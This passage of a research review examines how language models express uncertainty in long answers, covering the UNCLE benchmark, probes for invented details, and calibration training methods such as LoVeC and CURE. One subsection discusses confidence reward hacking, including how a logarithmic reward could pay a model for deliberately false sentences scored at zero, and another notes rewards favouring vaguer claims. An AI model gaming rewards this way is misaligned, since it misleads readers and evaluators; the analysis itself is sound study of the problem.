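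The number of claims may affect the chance that a whole biography is right more than the fall in accuracy does. If errors are independent and accuracy is 94.5%, 12 claims are all true 51% of the time, but 60 claims are all true only 3% of the time. If accuracy also drops to 90.5%, the chance for 60 claims falls to 0.25%.

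## Do models express doubt about the same fact less well in a long answer?

The biography experiments measured how often claims were true at different lengths, but not whether the model sounded less sure of the false ones. Wording is harder to compare than accuracy because a model that writes freely chooses its own facts. One biography of the botanist may express doubt about who taught her, and another may not mention her teacher. A fair comparison requires asking the model for the same facts twice, once in separate questions and once in a single paragraph.

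Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *UNCLE*. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and concern people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. About 4,000 long prompts each call for a paragraph covering a list of facts, and more than 20,000 short questions cover the same facts one at a time. For the film *V for Vendetta*, the long prompt lists its duration, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards, and six short questions cover these separately. Both formats also include an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of.

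The researchers ask the model each short question five times, with some randomness switched on, and count the fact as known if at least one answer is correct. The model then answers in both formats, and GPT-4o labels the model's treatment of each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. These labels don't distinguish "probably 1841" from "I have no idea", so ECE and AUROC don't apply.

An ideal model would correctly state every fact it knows and express doubt about every fact it doesn't know. UNCLE measures these two abilities separately and also reports expression accuracy, the share of all facts that the model handles correctly. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models, with the short format first.

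| Model | Known facts stated correctly (short / long) | Unknown facts doubted (short / long) | Expression accuracy (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.1 / 87.2 | 3.1 / 6.0 | 81.1 / 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.4 / 87.9 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 74.7 / 66.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4 / 96.1 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 84.7 / 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 95.5 / 94.5 | 2.9 / 0.8 | 76.7 / 70.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2 / 81.6 | 2.4 / 1.1 | 55.8 / 50.7 |
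| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.6 / 83.4 | 5.4 / 1.9 | 68.8 / 61.0 |

All ten models had higher expression accuracy in short answers. But none expressed doubt about more than 6% of unknown facts in either format, although the prompt included an instruction to express uncertainty. Eight models expressed doubt about unknown facts slightly more often in short answers, one of them by only 0.05 points, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so more often in long ones.

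### Where the gap comes from

Expression accuracy is an average of the other two measures, weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts. GPT-4's figures imply that about 85% of the facts were known. In short answers, its better handling of known facts therefore added about 6.7 points to its score, while its lower rate of doubt took away about 0.4. For Mixtral 8x7B, doubt accounts for about one point of the nearly eight-point gap between formats. A version of GPT-4 that stated every known fact correctly and never expressed doubt would score 85%, more than the real one did in either format. The gap therefore mostly reflects how well the models recall facts, and is little evidence of how well they express doubt.

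Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the largest gap, at 12.7 points, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. Its two rates changed by only 1.3 and 1.8 points between formats, and an average with fixed weights can't change by more than the larger of those. DeepSeek-Chat's gap is also too large, at 6.1 points when the changes in its rates allow at most 2.1. Either some of these numbers are wrong or they cover different sets of facts. GPT-4's gap is consistent with its rates, so it is safer to quote.

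The design also favors short answers because it uses short questions to determine which facts the model knows. Suppose a model could recall 100 facts only when asked about them separately, and another 100 only while writing a paragraph. The two formats would be equally good, but UNCLE would treat only the first 100 facts as known, so short answers would get a perfect score on known facts and long answers would get zero. Omissions also put long answers at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o is told to mark a fact as incorrect if the paragraph doesn't mention it, while a model can hardly overlook the only question in a prompt.

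UNCLE also sets a low bar for knowledge, since it counts a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five attempts. A model that gets a fact right one time in five has a 67% chance of meeting that bar. Doubt about such a fact would be sensible, but UNCLE counts it as a failure.

Some evidence that doesn't rely on the "known" label suggests a real difference in recall. For nine of the ten models, facts stated without doubt were more often correct in short answers than in long ones, although omissions affect this comparison too. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) also found that almost all of the 16 small open models they tested were more accurate in short answers. They asked each model 3,000 questions, both separately and in groups of five, but didn't measure doubt. For about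 a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other. In the grouped format, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth, though the later questions may have been harder.

UNCLE also reports the share of a model's doubts that concern facts it doesn't know. In GPT-4's long answers, that share was 14%. About 15% of all the facts were unknown to GPT-4, so doubting facts at random would have worked about as well. For five of the six open models, the share of doubts that concerned unknown facts was higher in long answers than in short ones, the reverse of the headline result. The four closed models can't be compared this way, because their short-answer figures imply more doubt about known facts than is possible given their high rates of correct statements.

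The most direct comparison would count the facts that a model doubts in one format and states with certainty in the other. Yang and colleagues plot these counts, but their caption defines the category "U-C" as doubt in the short answer and certainty in the long one, while their discussion uses the opposite definition. Their tables are a better guide, and show that the models expressed almost no doubt in either format, with only a slight difference between the two.

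### Doubt left unsaid and doubt in the wrong place

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways long answers fail to express doubt properly. In uncertainty suppression, the model leaves out its doubt, for example by stating flatly that a botanist married in 1869 when it has no reliable memory of the date. In uncertainty misalignment, it attaches doubt to the wrong claim, for example by writing that her birthplace is unclear even though it correctly answers "Bristol" when asked where she was born. Encouraging a model to hedge more can reduce suppression but make misalignment worse.

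The training method first teaches the model to express doubt, then teaches it which claims to doubt. For the first stage, a program splits a model's answer into claims and checks each one. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims as expressions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when she married", leaves the true claims alone, and joins them all into a paragraph. The model is trained on these paragraphs. For the second stage, GPT-4o also writes bad examples that express doubt about the true claims and state the false ones flatly. The model is then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, to prefer the first rewrite to the original answer and the original answer to the bad example.

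On biographies by Llama 3 8B, the share of claims stated flatly that were true rose from 52% to 71%, and the number of false ones per biography fell from 20.4 to 4.8. The model didn't need to learn any new facts, since a false claim that becomes an expression of doubt no longer counts as false. But the number of true claims stated flatly also fell, from about 22 per biography to about 12, as estimated from these averages.

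After training, a doubted claim was also more likely to be one the model got wrong, though this improvement was smaller. The researchers tested this by turning each doubted claim into a short question and checking whether the model answered it incorrectly. In biographies, 71% of the doubts passed this test, compared with 65% when the researchers only asked the model to express uncertainty. On LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics, the share rose from 30% to 48%, so more than half of the doubts in those answers still concerned facts that the model could supply or failed the test in some other way.

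### Training in one format and testing in the other

Yang and colleagues used UNCLE to test whether a model that learns to express doubt in short answers also does so in long ones, and vice versa. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on either short or long answers, using the same number of examples and the same two training stages. The table gives the results. Its column for known facts doubted isn't in the paper but follows from the paper's other figures.

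| Trained on | Tested on | Unknown facts doubted | Known facts doubted | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Long answers | 1.1% | 1% | 81.6% |
| Short answers | Long answers | 13.4% | 9% | 73.7% |
| Long answers | Long answers | 40.7% | 17% | 57.6% |
| Neither | Short answers | 2.4% | 2% | 89.2% |
| Short answers | Short answers | 38.6% | 14% | 79.5% |
| Long answers | Short answers | 71.3% | 36% | 61.0% |

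Training on long answers carried over to short ones better than the reverse. After training on long answers, the model expressed doubt about 71.3% of unknown facts in short ones. After training on short answers, it expressed doubt about only 13.4% of unknown facts in long ones. It also doubted 9% of the facts it knew there, so its doubt did little to separate unknown facts from known ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with 58.1% after training on long answers and testing on short ones, and 10.8% after training on short answers and testing on long ones.

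The 71.3% came with a large drop in the share of known facts stated correctly in short answers, from 89.2% to 61.0%, almost entirely because the model now expressed doubt about facts it could have supplied. In long answers, the losses on known facts nearly canceled the gains on unknown ones, so expression accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the reader. Someone checking a drug dose may accept many needless doubts to avoid one confident error, but someone reading about a film probably won't.

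Length may not be the only reason for the uneven transfer. The short training questions came from TriviaQA, but the long ones included biographies, which are also one of UNCLE's five subjects. The rule for expressing doubt also differed: the model learned to do so in short answers if any of its ten sampled answers was wrong, and in long answers for claims that a fact-checker had rejected. A cleaner experiment would use the same facts and the same rule in both sets.

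Prompting left an even larger gap between short and long answers. When Llama 3 8B saw ten worked examples of doubtful answers before each question, it expressed doubt about 86% of unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones. In short answers, it also stated only 23% of known facts correctly, so the examples had mostly made it express doubt whether or not the fact was known.

### What a model's activations reveal

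A model might fail to express doubt because nothing inside it distinguishes true claims from false ones, or because its wording doesn't reflect that distinction. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal distinction by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes estimate, as each token appears, whether it belongs to an invented name, date, place or citation. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled these items in the training answers by searching the web for each one.

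On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe of the model's activations detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. A method that measured how much repeated samples varied in meaning reached only 0.71. The activations therefore contained much more information about which details were invented than these samples did. The model may not have been able to easily put that information into words, though, since the probe had learned from thousands of labeled examples.

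The researchers tested transfer with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On short questions, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short questions stayed about 0.10 behind, however many examples they had. The difference is in the same direction as in UNCLE but much smaller. This may be partly because AUROC measures only ranking, while UNCLE's results also depend on how readily a model expresses doubt.

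Other studies differ on how far probes transfer. *From Signals to Transfer*, a 2026 study of probes trained on short questions, found that they performed reasonably well on long factual answers about a single person or thing. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, also from 2026, tested the probes published by Obeso and colleagues on news summaries and answers to medical research questions, and found that they performed close to chance. Those tasks depend more on a supplied document than on recalled facts, so the two findings may be compatible.

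Even on familiar material, the probes are not ready to replace a fact-checker. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine items, the best ones catch about 70% of invented ones. The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with only 84% of them in a sample of 50. Probes of this kind also target invented items, so they may miss false connections between real ones. For example, they may miss the error if a biography names a real surgeon as the botanist's husband when she married someone else, because no name in the sentence is invented.

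### Newer models

Since UNCLE, researchers have mostly asked instead whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for aiming at this match in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They reason that models can't separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to withhold only the false ones. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. If the model instead hedges its doubtful answers suitably, readers keep the information and know to be careful with it. Yona and colleagues accept that such hedges can't warn readers about errors that a model makes consistently.

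The usual score for this match compares a statement's decisiveness, or how certain its wording sounds to a reader, with the model's internal confidence, usually measured as the share of further samples that don't contradict the statement. If "She was probably born in 1841" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and nine of ten samples don't contradict it, the gap is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. Researchers then average the scores so that each level of internal confidence counts equally. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), an average of 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, because it scores well where its confidence is high and badly where it is low.

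Recent models score closer to 0.5 than to 1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on ten sets of questions. Even with prompts designed to improve the match, GPT-5 averaged 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. Two 8-billion-parameter models scored above 0.8 after learning to give each sentence a numerical confidence, which another model then put into words. The scores are for whole sentences, so a single hedge may cover several claims.

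A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always marked 80% confidence, for example, a reader could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated a model's average internal confidence in sentences containing each phrase, then used that average to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points within the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error across datasets was only 12 points, but its phrases all marked nearly the same confidence, so there was little variation to predict.

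Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Readers can learn something from whether that model hedges, but little that holds across subjects from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

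Reasoning training can widen the gap between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning examples, scoring the models' reasoning steps. The trained version had picked up phrases of hesitation and self-correction, and its decisiveness on graduate-level questions was 0.46, down from 0.80, even though one measure of internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Results like this depend on how researchers define internal confidence. Across the models tested, the correlation between the wording of a reasoning trace and its internal confidence was 0.63 when confidence was calculated from token probabilities, but 0.10 when it was calculated from repeated samples.

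Readers care more about whether hedges mark false claims than about whether they match the model's internal confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) measured the first of these in models that had not been asked to hedge. They hedged only 25% of their wrong answers, and 11% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. A hedge is therefore some evidence of an error, but wording separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

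Some of the questions in that study didn't specify whom or what they were about. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. This omission could do more harm in a biography, where an unstated choice between two people of the same name affects every claim.

None of these 2026 studies compares the doubt that models express about the same facts when asked for them separately and in a paragraph. There appears to be no such test of current models, so it is unknown whether GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or their successors express doubt about a given fact less well in a long answer.

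## Can a model learn to state its confidence in each claim as it writes?

LoGU teaches a model to express doubt in sentences like "I am not sure when she married". Several groups have instead trained models to attach a number to every sentence or claim, because a number also shows how large the doubt is, and researchers can score it with the same rules they use for single answers. The results are promising for small models, but long answers make the training harder.

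### One reward for many claims

Much of this work uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely. In a biography, every claim and every confidence figure therefore gets the same adjustment, regardless of which ones raised or lowered the score.

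*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested a reward that combines truth and calibration. Each claim earns one point minus its Brier penalty, and another point if it is true. Suppose a model writes two biographies of the botanist, each with ten claims. The table leaves out a fixed deduction per claim, which is the same for both biographies.

| | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
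| True claims | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Confidence in true claims | 95% | 70% |
| Confidence in false claims | 95% | 40% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Reward per claim | 1.81 | 1.48 |

Only biography B's confidence figures separate true claims from false ones, but biography A gets a higher reward, almost entirely because more of its claims are true. Training then reinforces the 95% confidence that biography A gives its one false claim and discourages the 40% confidence that biography B gives its four false claims. Removing the points for truth wouldn't help, because biography A also has the better Brier score.

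*AnchorCredit* (2026) describes this as a general problem for answers with several scored parts, since the adjustment for the whole answer can be the opposite of what a single part needs. It instead assigns the credit for each part to the sentences associated with that part.

The combined reward also gives a model less reason to distinguish its true claims from its false ones as it becomes more truthful. If half of its claims are true, writing 50% after each one gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per claim, so the model can gain a lot by working out which are false. If 90% are true, writing 90% after each one gives an average penalty of only 0.09. Liu and Wang found that about 95% of the confidence figures rose above 90% under the combined reward, whether or not the claims were true.

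This training barely improved how well the model's confidence ranked true claims above false ones. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false answers, AUROC was 0.605 before training and 0.608 after it with four sampled answers per prompt. Sixteen samples raised it to 0.620, and giving more weight to the rarer false claims raised it to 0.621. Using GRPO for calibration alone gave 0.602, so the reward for true claims was not the only obstacle.

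Even when an answer makes only one claim, the training signal can be too weak to change what a model writes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3 14B for 437 steps with a reward like the one Damani and colleagues used. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned their runs only lightly, so better settings might have worked. For single answers, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separately compares a sample's reasoning and its confidence with the other samples, so that each gets its own adjustment.

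### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, where 10 means near certainty. The method, LoVeC, doesn't penalize a false sentence much as long as the model gives it a low score. It has four steps:

1. The model learns the format from example answers with a score after each sentence.
2. It writes several scored paragraphs about a subject, such as a person or a disease.
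3. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with evidence from the web and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10.
4. GRPO rewards paragraphs whose scores are close to the checker's ratings.

The core of the reward is logarithmic. If c is the model's score and f is the checker's rating, both divided by ten, a sentence earns

f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

The best possible value is zero. For a sentence that is either entirely true or entirely false, the formula gives these values:

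| Model's score | Sentence true | Sentence false | Average if 70% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −13.82 | −4.14 |

The honest score of 7 has the best average, as expected under a proper scoring rule. A false sentence with a score of 10 would get an infinite penalty, so the code treats 10 as 99.9999%. Writing 10 instead of 9 is worthwhile only if the sentence is at least about 99% likely to be true.

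This severity seems to help. On WildHallu, the set of subjects that people had asked chatbots about, calibration error was 2.5% with the logarithmic reward, 8.7% with squared distance and 10.8% with plain distance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the logarithmic reward's success to its being a proper rule. But the squared rule is proper too, so the heavier penalty for confident errors more likely explains the difference between those two.

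Zhang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. In the free test, the model writes its own text and scores it as it writes. In the fixed-text test, every model scores the same sentences one by one, so a model can't look better by choosing easier facts. The table gives fixed-text results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the sentences by confidence matches their order by accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 100 means the same order.

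| Method | Calibration error, WildHallu | Rank correlation, WildHallu | Calibration error, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| Examples only | 15.2 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 56.0 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 2.5 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 5.0 | 60.4 | 7.3 | 65.6 |
| Sampling (LUQ) | 21.5 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 63.8 |

On WildHallu, the untrained model has a calibration error of 6.0, lower than that of the sampling method or the model trained on examples. But its rank correlation is 9.1, so its scores are almost no help in deciding which sentences to doubt. It resembles the constant predictor from the ten-claim example, whose confidence happens to match average accuracy. On biographies, the untrained model's calibration error is four times as high. Training on examples made calibration on WildHallu worse but ranking much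 better, so someone who looked only at calibration error would have rejected that training even though it was useful.

LUQ, which compares a text with further samples from the same model, ranks sentences about as well as LoVeC with GRPO, but LoVeC is better calibrated and ran about 20 times faster. The two methods also seem to pick up different errors. In the free test on biographies, averaging LUQ with the DPO version of LoVeC raised rank correlation from 67.4 to 72.5, but it also raised calibration error from 6.1 to 18.0.

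The DPO version trains on pairs of paragraphs with identical sentences but different confidence scores. The preferred paragraph uses the checker's ratings as its scores, and the other uses random wrong scores. Because the text is the same, training can't favor one paragraph for its facts, which avoids the problem in the two botanist biographies.

Reinforcement learning also taught the model to treat the scores as a scale. After a false sentence about a program called MiniGPT4, the three most probable scores, in order, were 2, 3 and 4 for the GRPO version and 0, 10 and 1 for the version trained only on examples.

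Each score depends partly on the earlier ones. In the fixed-text test, the model normally sees the scores it has already given. When Zhang and colleagues hid them, the GRPO version's rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 57.0 to 43.0. They suggest that earlier scores help the model focus on the current sentence. Earlier scores may instead indicate how accurate the model is on the subject overall. That would help it rank sentences about a famous person above those about an obscure one, but would help less in finding the one false sentence in a biography.

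LoVeC can still give a false sentence a high score. In one example, an answer about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, it gave 8 to the statement that the ruling moved the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisors. The ruling gave that role to the judge, as the answer's last sentence correctly implies. LoVeC gave a 5 to another false sentence, about the ruling's effect on the states.

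### Could a model earn more by being wrong?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on single answers with only a logarithmic or Brier reward, and confidence reward hacking cut its accuracy to nearly zero on all four question sets.

LoVeC's reward still gives the model some incentive to make deliberate errors. Its published code rescales the logarithmic formula so that a perfect match earns 31.6 points, and adds up to 1.5 points for accuracy. By these figures, a deliberately false sentence with a confidence score of 0 earns 31.6, while a sentence with a 70% chance of being true and a score of 7 earns only about 28.6 on average. The best choice is an obvious truth with a score of 10, which earns 33.1.

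Yet Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the model trained with LoVeC exploited this. With GRPO, average accuracy on WildHallu was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, and answers were only about four words shorter. The model may have written a deliberate falsehood followed by a zero too rarely for training to reinforce it much. GRPO also penalized moving far from the original model. The problem might appear with longer training, so these checks would be worth repeating.

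### A list of claims before the answer

Liu and Wang's own method, CURE, rates claims instead of sentences. The model first reasons about the question, noting what it is unsure of and why. Before writing its answer, it lists separate claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.95 for a claim about the botanist's birthplace and 0.3 for one about her wedding. The system then drops the claims below 0.8, and the model turns the rest into an answer that shows their confidence.

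Training begins with about 3,000 examples in this format. Further training with GRPO then discourages claims that don't answer the question, can't be checked or go beyond the model's reasoning. This was necessary because of outputs like an early one that gave 99% confidence to the claim that a series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table, without naming the series. A checker couldn't tell from the claim alone that the question had listed hydrogen, lithium and boron, which are not the first three.

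In the next stage, which trains confidence, the model writes four lists for each prompt, and the researchers take the one with the worst Brier score. A larger model rewrites only the confidence figures and the reasons for them, aiming for above 0.8 if the evidence supports a claim, about 0.5 if it is inconclusive and near 0 if it doesn't support the claim. DPO then teaches the model to prefer the corrected list to the original, which makes the same claims, as in LoVeC's pairs.

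The last stage trains truthfulness with GRPO. A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. This reward applies only to the words of the claims, not to the tokens that express confidence, so the model isn't directly rewarded for writing 99% after every claim. *ReDoubt*, a method for single answers described by Wang and colleagues, uses the opposite order, training for correctness first and confidence afterwards.

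These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | ECE, FactBench | AUROC, FactBench | Accuracy, biographies | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.162 | 0.541 | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After learning the format | 0.157 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After confidence training | 0.159 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After truthfulness training | 0.136 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

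On FactBench, CURE improved both calibration and ranking. On biographies, accuracy rose by 20 points, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was often wrong and had uniformly low confidence, which happened to give it a low ECE. This doesn't explain why the original model's AUROC was also slightly better. The comparison is imperfect because the original model's confidence came from token probabilities, while CURE writes its confidence out.

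The final Brier score on biographies was 0.268, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by writing 50% after every claim. The stated confidences therefore can't be read as literal probabilities, even though claims given higher confidence are somewhat more likely to be correct.

Most of the gain in biography accuracy appeared during confidence training, even though that stage left the claims in each training pair unchanged. This is likely because better confidence figures put more false claims below 0.8, where the system drops them. If so, much of the gain came from leaving claims out, not from recalling more facts.

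Confidence training also improved ranking more than calibration. On FactBench it raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE hardly changed and the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214. This may be because the corrected figures reflect what the checker found, not how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. If the model is equally unsure of ten claims and seven turn out to be true, the right confidence for all ten is 70%, but the corrected figures are above 80% for seven of them and nearly 0 for three. DPO on such pairs rewards moving in the right direction, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't ensure that the model learns to state 70%.

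Another argument for training confidence separately is that it can better rank correct claims above incorrect ones. On FactBench, the combined reward with eight samples had a better Brier score than CURE (0.181 versus 0.195) but a worse AUROC (0.612 versus 0.667).

It is also unclear why GRPO taught calibration in LoVeC but failed to in Liu and Wang's tests. LoVeC's reward is more severe and gives little weight to truth, and each of its answers is a single paragraph about one subject. LoVeC's rank correlation may also depend more on differences between subjects. A direct comparison would test both rewards on the same questions with the same measures.

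### What an AUROC of 0.667 means for a reader

An AUROC of 0.667 means that a true claim has higher confidence than a false one in two out of three comparisons. Suppose a biography has nine true claims and one false one, and the reader checks them in order, starting with the lowest confidence. On average, three true claims will have lower confidence than the false one, so the reader finds the error on the fourth check. It would take 5.5 checks on average in random order, about five with the original model's FactBench AUROC of 0.541, and one with perfect ranking.

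CURE therefore saves the reader one or two checks out of ten. This helps someone who has time to check only a few claims, but it doesn't justify trusting the rest. The real saving could be smaller, because this AUROC pools claims from different answers.

The gain extends beyond one family of models. With Qwen3 4B, CURE raised AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661 on FactBench and from 0.513 to 0.672 on biographies. But better confidence estimates don't give a small model facts it doesn't know, and even after training, only 24.6% of the claims in those biographies were true.

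### Labels in place of numbers

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) express confidence with labels in the model's reasoning instead of probabilities. They check the claims in each reasoning step and label the step reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to draw on the reliable steps, and the model learns from these examples to produce both the labels and the more careful answer.

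The evaluation used a version of VeriScore that combines the share of supported claims with how many there are, so a model can't do well just by writing very little. On biographies, Qwen3 14B's score rose from 43.5 to 54.7, while reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward reached only 47.7. This supports the idea that a model benefits from assessing its material before it writes, but these scores measure factual quality, not how well the labels match the truth.

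### Learning from the final answer alone

LoVeC and CURE need a verdict on every sentence or claim. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained confidence in each step of a mathematical solution using only the final answer, which a program can check. The model writes a confidence for each step. Training combines these into one confidence for the whole solution and uses the usual reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty.

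They compared two ways of combining the step confidences into one figure for the whole solution, multiplying them or taking the lowest. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps with 80% confidence each. The product is 11%, so the Brier penalty is only about 0.01, even though the model was far too confident in at least one step. The minimum is 80%, which gives a penalty of 0.64. To get the smaller penalty using the minimum, the model has to lower its confidence in at least one step to 11%, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

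Whether the minimum or the product works better depends on how errors are related. Suppose a ten-step solution has a 38% chance of being right, about the average for the trained models. If errors always occur together, each step also has a 38% chance of being right, and the minimum is correct. Training on the product would teach the model to be overconfident in every step, because ten equal confidences must each be about 91% to multiply to 38%. If errors are independent, each step is about 91% likely to be right, and the product is correct. Training on the minimum would teach the model to lower its confidence in at least one step to 38%.

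Wu and colleagues found that confidence figures in the same solution were highly correlated and that wrong solutions often contained several errors. Both findings favor the minimum for judging steps, and their results support this. They trained Qwen3 4B and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins.

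| Training | AUROC, steps | Calibration error, steps | AUROC, whole solutions | Calibration error, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Product | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Minimum | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.863 | 0.220 |

The minimum was better for steps, and the product was better for whole solutions. The product may have done better there because it reflects the doubt in every step, while the minimum reflects only one. The minimum has a related weakness in training. If three steps are wrong, low confidence in one of them is enough to make the minimum low, so confidence in the other two can stay high.

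Training made the step figures much better at ranking than at giving probabilities. With the minimum, their Brier score was 0.251, about what a model would get by giving every step the average accuracy, 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, had a lower calibration error (0.130) but a lower AUROC (0.719). About 89% of its steps were right, so high confidence throughout was usually justified.

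GPT-5 judged the steps with access to the correct final answer, so it may have marked steps more harshly in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The two trained models also wrote different steps, so part of the difference between them could come from the steps themselves.

Predicting whether a solution will succeed is different from judging each step. Wu and colleagues also tried reading confidence from the critic, a part of the training system that estimates the chance of success after each token. It was the best calibrated of their methods for whole solutions on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.061. But within a solution, its estimate fell when the text reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it. The same distinction applies to the confidence figures in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), where an agent states at each step how likely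 the whole task is to succeed. A low figure can show that the task is going badly without showing where the error is.

A biography has no final answer that shows whether its earlier claims were right. A checker could label a whole biography as flawless or flawed, but it would still have to check every claim, so this would save little work. If each biography made twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the checker would also label about two in three biographies as flawed, without showing the model which claims were wrong.

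### Imperfect judges and compound claims

When an automatic checker provides the labels, a model learns to predict the checker's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Random checking errors make a calibrated model look overconfident about its surest claims, so they would train it to report too little confidence in them. Consistent errors are worse. For example, the model may learn to doubt a true claim about the botanist's teacher because the checker can't find it in Wikipedia.

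Testing a model with the same checker used to train it can hide these errors. CURE used VeriScore for both training and testing. LoVeC's GRPO version learned from a copy of the model that was given web evidence, and GPT-4o judged the tests. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human raters, whose correlation with each other was 0.91. This suggests that GPT-4o ranks sentences much as the human raters did, but a checker that rated every sentence two points too low could have the same correlation.

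LoVeC's scores are also ambiguous because a sentence can make several claims. "She was born in Bristol in 1841 and trained at Kew" makes three. If the model is certain that about 70% of a sentence is accurate, the logarithmic formula favors a score of 7. It also favors 7 if the sentence has a 70% chance of being entirely true and is otherwise entirely false. The reader can't tell these cases apart from the score, just as with a single figure for a whole biography.

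CURE's lists reduce this problem but don't remove it. One example claim in its training prompt gives the number of people executed after the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the method and the date, all with a single confidence of 1.0. Two other examples show how a model can gain confidence by being less precise. The claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed "several" has 0.95. The vaguer wording is sensible when the number is uncertain, but CURE's truthfulness reward is the same for a vague truth as for a precise one, so a model could improve its scores by telling the reader less.

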